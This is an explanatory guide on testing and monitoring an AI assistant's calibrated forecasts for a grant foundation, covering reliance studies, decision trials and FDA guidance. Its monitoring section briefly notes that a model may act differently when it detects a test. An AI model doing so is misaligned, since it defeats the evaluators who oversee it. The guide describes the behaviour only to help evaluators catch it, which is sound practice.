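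People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence number if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, seeing only its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was less accurate at higher confidence, participants' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people never really learned the pattern. The foundation's reviewers will not get feedback after every judgement, as these participants did, so the programme officer should recalibrate the numbers before showing them.

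### When the reader has information of her own

Even a calibrated probability that everyone understands can mislead someone who combines it with her own judgement. Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 proposals a 70% chance of success. Of the 50 that a reviewer likes, 60% would succeed, and of the 50 that she doubts, 80% would. The 70% is correct on average, but if she favours the proposals she likes, she will fund the half that is less likely to succeed.

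Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards players saw so that the players' own impressions matched the AI's confidence well or badly. Among players whose first guess was not the best, those in the group with the worst match were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the best guess than those in the other two groups. Adjusting the AI's numbers to account for players' own confidence improved the results by only about two points.

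The programme officer can check the finished projects for this problem. She needs the reviewers' own probabilities, recorded before they saw the assistant's, and two reliability diagrams, one for the projects the reviewers liked and one for those they doubted.

### Following too much and too little

People who rely too heavily on a system repeat its mistakes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Whether such a tool helps depends on how often it is right. In a hypothetical case where clinicians were right 55% of the time without the tool, it would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve their accuracy.

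Advice can also remove doubts that people were right to have. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by 16 percentage points and accuracy by 18. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect. Reviewers at the foundation should therefore be able to record that they cannot judge a proposal, and the programme officer should check whether they do so less often once they see the assistant's numbers.

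In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by contrast, dermatologists relied too little on the AI. In 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 139 times. In 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer 82 times. The advice therefore gained them 57 correct answers. Following it every time would have gained them 815, although the gain would have been smaller with a less accurate system.

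Telling people how accurate a system is does not necessarily lead them to rely on it appropriately. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was similar, at 48.8%.

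*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which ten described over-reliance or related biases. Other studies found that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after seeing a system make an error, even when the system was performing as well as expected. The review does not show how often ignored alerts harm patients.

Ignoring an alert can be reasonable when the patient's risk is below the threshold for acting. Most patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model did not have sepsis, so a nurse who assumed every alert was false would usually have been right. But if a quick examination is worthwhile at a 10% risk, she should still respond to alerts that are right 20% of the time.

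The same applies to the foundation's 350 flagged proposals. If busy reviewers read a random half of them, they can expect to find 40 successes among 135 others, which cuts the net benefit from 0.05 to 0.025. If they instead skip 135 proposals that would all have failed, the net benefit rises from 0.05 to 0.065. The programme officer therefore needs to know which flags reviewers ignore as well as how many.

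### When people and AI do better together

Adding human judgement to a system's forecasts can make them less accurate. In the preprint *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this with 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair of projects, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 on camera, without outside help. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the money the projects eventually raised, compared with 0.45 for the best investor. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone.

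The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor never discussed a project with the model or saw its reasons. With only 30 projects, the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could also be chance. But a drop is what simple arithmetic predicts. If two rankings correlate with the outcome at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at c, their average correlates with the outcome at about

(r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2(1 + c)).

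Given the values 0.74 and 0.45, the reported 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, the top of the range Csaszar and colleagues give for investors and leading models. The average would have beaten the model only if c had been below about 0.29. The investor's ranking added very little information because the investor was less accurate than the model and mostly agreed with it.

The study also shows that the best forecaster depends on the decision. A combined ranking from 346 managers had a correlation of 0.19 with the outcome, compared with 0.45 for the best investor. Yet the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the investor's raised 50%. A funder who can back only a few projects might have done better with the managers.

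*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 77 people in small teams forecast the outcomes of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, 42 of them with access to a language model.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
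| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model beat all four models, the best of which scored 0.046. Another nine people, who used the model to check a guess, did worse than if they had always answered 50%. The average score with AI across all 42 people was 0.136, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models alone. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, according to how they had worked, so the results do not show that teaching the successful style would make anyone more accurate.

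Other combinations have worked better, such as Alur and colleagues' average of AI forecasts and market prices. Ming cites work by Zöller and colleagues in which groups of people and AI systems together diagnosed written medical cases most accurately. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a large field experiment in which human input improved retail demand forecasts when conditions were stable and forecast horizons were long.

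Combining people's judgments with an AI system's seems to help when the two are similarly accurate and make different mistakes, or when people can tell which cases the system has got wrong. The foundation's reviewers and assistant may make different mistakes. Thelwall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between their best model and grant reviewers. If the foundation's assistant and reviewers disagreed as much, an equal average of the two would beat the assistant alone if the reviewers' correlation with outcomes were at least about 60% of the assistant's. The programme officer can estimate all three correlations from finished projects before she decides how to combine the rankings.

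### A trial without outcomes

To test the effect on decisions, the programme officer can recruit 60 outside reviewers and assign 20 at random to each of three groups. One group sees the assistant's recommendation without a number, and another sees it with a percentage. The third sees no advice but gets a second look at each proposal. She keeps each reviewer in the same group for every proposal, because someone who has learned what the percentages mean on one proposal may apply that to the next.

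The third group is necessary because people change their minds when they reread a case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing AI output, and changed their classification in 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the cases without AI, so it could not show how many of these changes the AI caused.

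Each reviewer receives 40 proposals, 20 of which are finished projects that the programme officer has disguised as new ones. The reviewer decides whether to fund each proposal and gives her own probability that it will succeed. She then sees either the advice or just the proposal again, and answers both questions a second time. A decision to fund a disguised project is right if the project met a criterion that the programme officer defined beforehand.

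With 400 planted decisions per group, the results might look like this:

| Group | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look only | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Recommendation without a number | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Recommendation with a percentage | 38 | 14 | 24 |

The recommendation without a number changed more decisions (70 compared with 52) but was less useful. An evaluator who measured only how often reviewers followed advice would have preferred it. The programme officer should also report each count as a share of the cases where that change was possible. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people keep a right answer when the AI's answer is wrong.

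These invented results would still be too weak a basis for choosing a display. Even if all 400 decisions were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of 14 between the last two groups. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 1,900 decisions per group, and more if reviewers tend to repeat their own mistakes.

Changes in opposite directions may not matter equally either. If the funding threshold is 20%, turning down a project that would have succeeded is four times as bad as funding one that would have failed. The programme officer should therefore calculate net benefit before and after the advice, and give each planted case the weight it would have in real use. A trial needs plenty of wrong advice to measure over-reliance, but if half the planted advice is wrong and only a fifth of real advice is, the unweighted totals will make the assistant look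 more harmful than it is.

Asking reviewers how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for recording their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, found that people were less confident when the display included uncertainty. That could be good or bad, depending on whether their decisions were right.

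The 20 real proposals have no known answers, but they can show whether advice makes reviewers' probabilities more alike. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group's combined judgement worse. If five reviewers' probabilities range from 30% to 80% before the advice and from 65% to 75% after it, their average may mostly reflect the assistant's number.

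### What planted cases cannot show

As in any test on finished projects, the planted cases include no rejected proposals, and the assistant may have been trained on the results. If so, its advice would be better in the trial than on new proposals, and reviewers would have good reason to rely on it more. The programme officer can write some of the advice herself to control how often it is wrong, but those cases test only how reviewers respond to a number, whatever its source.

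Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice may change how they use it, because they have already thought about the case. The results then apply only if the panel also decides before seeing the advice. A trial of a few weeks also cannot show whether reviewers will stop reading carefully after two years with the assistant, or lose trust in it after one embarrassing failure.

Tests with planted projects can show that reviewers recognise past successes more often with the assistant's help, but not that the foundation will get more working vaccines. That also depends on which proposals researchers submit and what happens to the ones the foundation rejects. If applicants learn that the assistant gives higher probabilities to proposals with detailed timetables, they will write more detailed timetables. Tests that use finished projects can't measure how that change would affect the panel's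 choices.

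## Deciding what the system may be used for, and monitoring it

The programme officer now has calibration figures, coherence checks, expert grades and a trial of reviewers' decisions. She should judge separately whether these results support each of a few specific claims about the assistant, and for which questions. Averaging them into one score would be a mistake, because good coherence could then offset poor calibration.

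### Claims the foundation may make

| Claim | Evidence required | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks cases usefully | On resolved claims about similar projects, higher confidence goes with more successes, and the ranking beats the reviewers' own scores | On recent projects, the ranking does no better than the reviewers' scores |
| Its probabilities are reliable within a stated range and horizon | Observed rates match the stated or recalibrated confidence on claims that played no part in the recalibration, in each group that matters to the panel | New results fall outside the expected range, or the model, prompt or kind of project changes and nobody has retested |
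| It improves decisions | In a randomised trial, reviewers who see its advice gain more net benefit than reviewers who only take a second look | A repeat trial finds no gain, or the panel stops using the advice as the trial's reviewers did |
| None of these | None, since this is the starting point for every new kind of question | Evidence for one of the other claims |

Coherence checks and expert grades cannot justify any of the first three claims on their own. But a serious coherence failure can rule out the claim that the probabilities are reliable, and expert grades help show whether a claim justified on funded projects also holds for rejected ones. One claim can also be justified without the others. For example, reviewers who have learned to discount an assistant's overconfident probabilities may still make better decisions with it.

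The programme officer should write down the pass marks before any results arrive. Otherwise she may look at a mediocre ranking and decide that it is good enough.

### The foundation's results

Over two years, the foundation funds 160 projects, and the programme officer scores one one-year milestone for each.

| Stated confidence | Milestones | Met | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 60 | 47 | 78% |
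| About 60% | 60 | 35 | 58% |
| About 30% | 40 | 13 | 33% |

If the 90% were right, about 54 of the first 60 teams would have met their milestone, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.3. Only 47 did, which is three standard deviations lower. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of a result this poor is about 0.6%. But if every pair of outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation would double and 47 would be only 1.5 standard deviations low. So she can't rule out that the shortfall came from a bad couple of years for the whole field. Still, 78% is her best estimate of what the assistant's 90% means, so she replaces the 90% with 78%.

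In the third year, she tests the correction on 40 new milestones that the assistant gave about a 90% chance of being met. The teams meet 30 of them, close to the 31 she expected. They have now met 77 out of 100 such milestones, which puts the true rate between about 68% and 84%.

She also repeats the decision trial with 120 new reviewers. Half see the corrected percentage, and the other half only take a second look. A decision counts as right if it matches whether the project met its one-year milestone. This table also includes the results of the other tests.

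| Test | One-year milestones | Ten-year success |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.70, compared with 0.61 for reviewers' scores | No outcomes yet |
| Separate answers for success and failure, average total | 103% | 116% |
| Expert grades of "acceptable" for the assistant | 62% | 51% |
| The same for two experienced reviewers | 64% and 59% | 53% and 49% |
| The same for a doctoral student | 40% | 50% |
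| Net gain in right decisions, out of 1,200 | 66 with the percentage, 10 with a second look | Not tested |

After seeing the percentage, reviewers corrected 112 wrong decisions and reversed 46 right ones, compared with 34 and 24 after a second look. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even if each reviewer's decisions were mildly correlated. Compared with a second look, the percentage led reviewers to fund 24 more successes and 32 fewer failures. At a funding threshold of 20%, this raises net benefit by 24/1,200 + 32/1,200 × 1/4, or about 0.027.

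The foundation may therefore make all three positive claims about one-year milestones for projects like the ones it tested. It should read the assistant's 90% as roughly 77%. The 60% and 30% need no correction so far, though their margins of error are about 12 and 15 points. For rejected proposals, the experts rated the assistant about as highly as experienced reviewers. This gives some support for using the assistant there, but only a few lottery-funded projects could test that use directly.

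These numbers can help the foundation schedule payments, decide which teams need extra support, and choose between proposals that the panel considers equally valuable. The foundation should not fund the 80 proposals with the highest numbers, because it would then mostly fund safe projects. A team repeating an established trial might get 95%, while a team with a new way of delivering vaccines might get 50%.

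### Why the one-year record does not validate ten-year forecasts

Suppose the assistant gives the vaccine project a 90% chance of meeting its first milestone and a 35% chance of producing a licensed vaccine within ten years. If the team cannot get a licence without first meeting the milestone, then

P(licence) = P(milestone) × P(licence given milestone).

The assistant's two answers imply that the last term is 39%. Correcting the first term from 90% to 77% lowers the chance of a licence to 30%. But this estimate still relies on the 39%, which covers nine years for which none of the assistant's forecasts have resolved. If the last term were really 5%, the chance of a licence would be about 4%, and if it were 60%, the chance would be 46%. The one-year record is equally compatible with a last term of 5% or 60%.

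The other tests give no reason to trust the ten-year figures. The separate answers for success and failure add up to far more than 100%. Asking for both together would make the numbers more coherent, but they would still be untested. The experts' grades are uninformative too, because the experts rated a doctoral student's ten-year forecasts as highly as those of experienced reviewers. The foundation can therefore claim only "none of these" for ten-year success.

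### Should anyone report a number that nobody can test?

The panel might want the 35% anyway. A public dispute about whether AI could cause human extinction raises the same issue. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe.

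Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened, so its probability can't be estimated that way. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either, because that figure would describe today's technology, while people are worried about future systems.

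That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that an unexplained guess does not provide one. In a new preface to the essay, republished in 2026, they stressed that they support forecasting in general, but that these particular numbers are "not the result of a validated model or method" (AI as Normal Technology).

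They also argue that a track record cannot be used to tell who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. They estimate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, the logarithmic score would need only about 110,000 forecasts, since their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. An evaluator who asked only about such events would need roughly 1,100 forecasts. Evaluators can therefore detect a forecaster who exaggerates ordinary rare risks. This would not show whether the forecaster's extinction forecasts are reliable, because skill at forecasting dam failures,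 for example, might not carry over to them.

### The case for giving numbers anyway

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies that words such as "negligible" conceal disagreement, because readers understand them differently. The critics also have implicit estimates. They say that restricting AI development would increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. They also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, without giving the range.

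The reply gives an example of two people, one who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The contradiction supports the reply in one way, since nobody could have found it if she had said "negligible" and "a bit more worrying". It also shows how easily people write down very small probabilities without thinking them through.

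The reply's other main example is Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers published contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows the value of tracking a forecast over time, but the question resolved within months and the forecasters had track records on similar questions.

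Telling the Future makes the more general point that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Usually that forecast is only that a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a disaster it values at $10 trillion. The measure is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.02%. Estimates of 0.38% and 3% are both above that, so the government need not decide between them. It would have to decide if a policy made sense only above 2%, and no one has validated either estimate.

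Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on their essay adds, fairly, that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

### Ranges, several models or no number

A range at least shows how much people disagree. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that an average misleads when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth expert puts it at 20%, the average is 2.1%, which none of them believes. But a range of probabilities is as hard to test as a single probability. If the assistant predicts that a treatment will reach between 1,000 and 50,000 patients, the foundation can eventually count them. If it puts the chance of a licence at between 5% and 40%, the result won't show whether the range was right, whether or not the project gets the licence.

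Asking several models takes little effort and can show that a probability depends on the choice of model. If five models give 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the panel should not base a decision on any single answer. Agreement between models is less informative because they often make the same errors.

Refusing to give a number prevents a guess from looking like a measurement. But the panel must still decide, and each member may rely on a private estimate that nobody records. A refusal is more useful if the system also lists the steps that must go right and gives the base rate for similar projects, where one exists.

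The foundation should store the assistant's probability of ten-year success for later scoring, but not show it to the panel. The panel can use a break-even probability instead. If the foundation values a licensed vaccine at $40 million, a $2 million grant is worthwhile when its chance of producing one is above 5%. Panel members can then say whether they think the chance is clearly above 5%, clearly below it or too close to call. If they disagree, the panel should record in the minutes that the decision rested on judgement.

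### Monitoring the assistant

**Time-stamped forecasts.** Before the panel meets, the foundation should save each forecast in a file that nobody can edit, along with the date, model version, prompt and sources. This prevents anyone from later choosing the more flattering of two answers. It also preserves the ten-year forecasts for whoever is programme officer in 2036.

**Early indicators.** For claims that take ten years to resolve, she can list events that should raise or lower the probability and write down by how much, before any of them happen. Some of these events are much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that in past projects, 90% of eventual successes met their first-year milestone, but so did 70% of eventual failures. For a project with a 20% chance of success, meeting the milestone raises the chance to only 24%, while missing it lowers the chance to 8%. The results of a first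 human trial would probably separate successes from failures better.

**Rejected advice.** When the panel overrules the assistant, she should find out later who was right. Suppose the panel funds 12 projects that the assistant gave about a 35% chance each of meeting their milestone, and 8 of them meet it. If the 35% were right, the chance of 8 or more would be less than 3%, so the panel probably knew something the assistant did not. She should read the panel's reasons and check whether the missing information could go into the prompt. It is harder to check cases where the panel rejects a proposal that the assistant gave a high chance, because she can follow the team's progress only if it finds another funder, and the teams that find one are likely to be stronger.

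**Retesting after changes.** Suppliers can change a model at any time, and the foundation may alter its prompt or the documents that the assistant can search. After any such change, the foundation can't claim that the probabilities are reliable until someone has retested the system. New outcomes take a year, but she can immediately run the old and new versions on the same 100 proposals. If their answers differ by two percentage points on average, the new version's average confidence can be at most two points further from the true success rate than the old version's. If they differ by ten, she should go back to the old version or stop showing the numbers. She should also repeat the coherence checks, and the decision trial if the advice looks different to reviewers.

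The supplier may change the system without announcing it. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, recommends running a fixed test every night to detect such changes. A weekly run would probably be enough for a foundation that makes 80 grants a year.

**Tests that look like real work.** A model may behave differently when it detects a test. For example, it may give more cautious probabilities when a proposal comes with an answer format typical of benchmarks. The programme officer should send test proposals through the same software as real ones, with the same instructions and at ordinary times. She can also resubmit some real proposals in an obvious test format. If the assistant's probabilities change more than they do when she resubmits a proposal unchanged, her earlier test results may not reflect its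 normal behaviour.

She would be slow to notice a decline from outcomes alone. If the success rate fell to 60% on milestones that the foundation expects teams to meet 77% of the time, she would need about 53 milestones to have a good chance of noticing. At 30 a year, that would take almost two years, so the faster checks matter even though they are weaker evidence of accuracy.

### What medical regulators ask for

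Medical regulators have faced many of the same problems, although their rules would not cover an assistant that only advises a foundation on grants. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output" and of how the manufacturer chose any thresholds. It also asks for results by subgroup and an account of any differences between the version tested and the version released. It suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could explain its calibration without proving that the probabilities are accurate. The FDA device centre's agenda for fiscal 2026 still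 listed the final version among its lower-priority work.

The FDA went further in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices built on generative AI. According to Innolitics, one of the paper's ten proposed areas of testing is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", and the paper treats false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Manufacturers would test the finished device instead of the underlying model alone, and independent experts would judge the answers. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the standard might be a clinician panel's consensus or the performance of a median clinician. Calibration would still need its own test, because matching a median clinician would not show that events the device gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

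None of this is a requirement yet. FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the agency's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing suitable frameworks in October.

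The FDA's approach to updates is more settled. Manufacturers can submit a plan in advance that describes future changes and the performance the device must maintain. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change made under such a plan does not need a new supplement to the device's approval, provided the device remains safe and effective. The foundation could write similar terms into its contract, requiring the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available during retesting.

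The discussion paper also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring being considered, including repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled cases and checks for drift. Innolitics strongly supports this trade-off, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a device, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has an interest in this view because its clients would save money before launch, but the argument is reasonable where errors show up quickly. The foundation could accept the same trade-off for one-year milestones. For ten-year forecasts, however, it would make about 800 grants before the first results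 could show that the assistant had been wrong.
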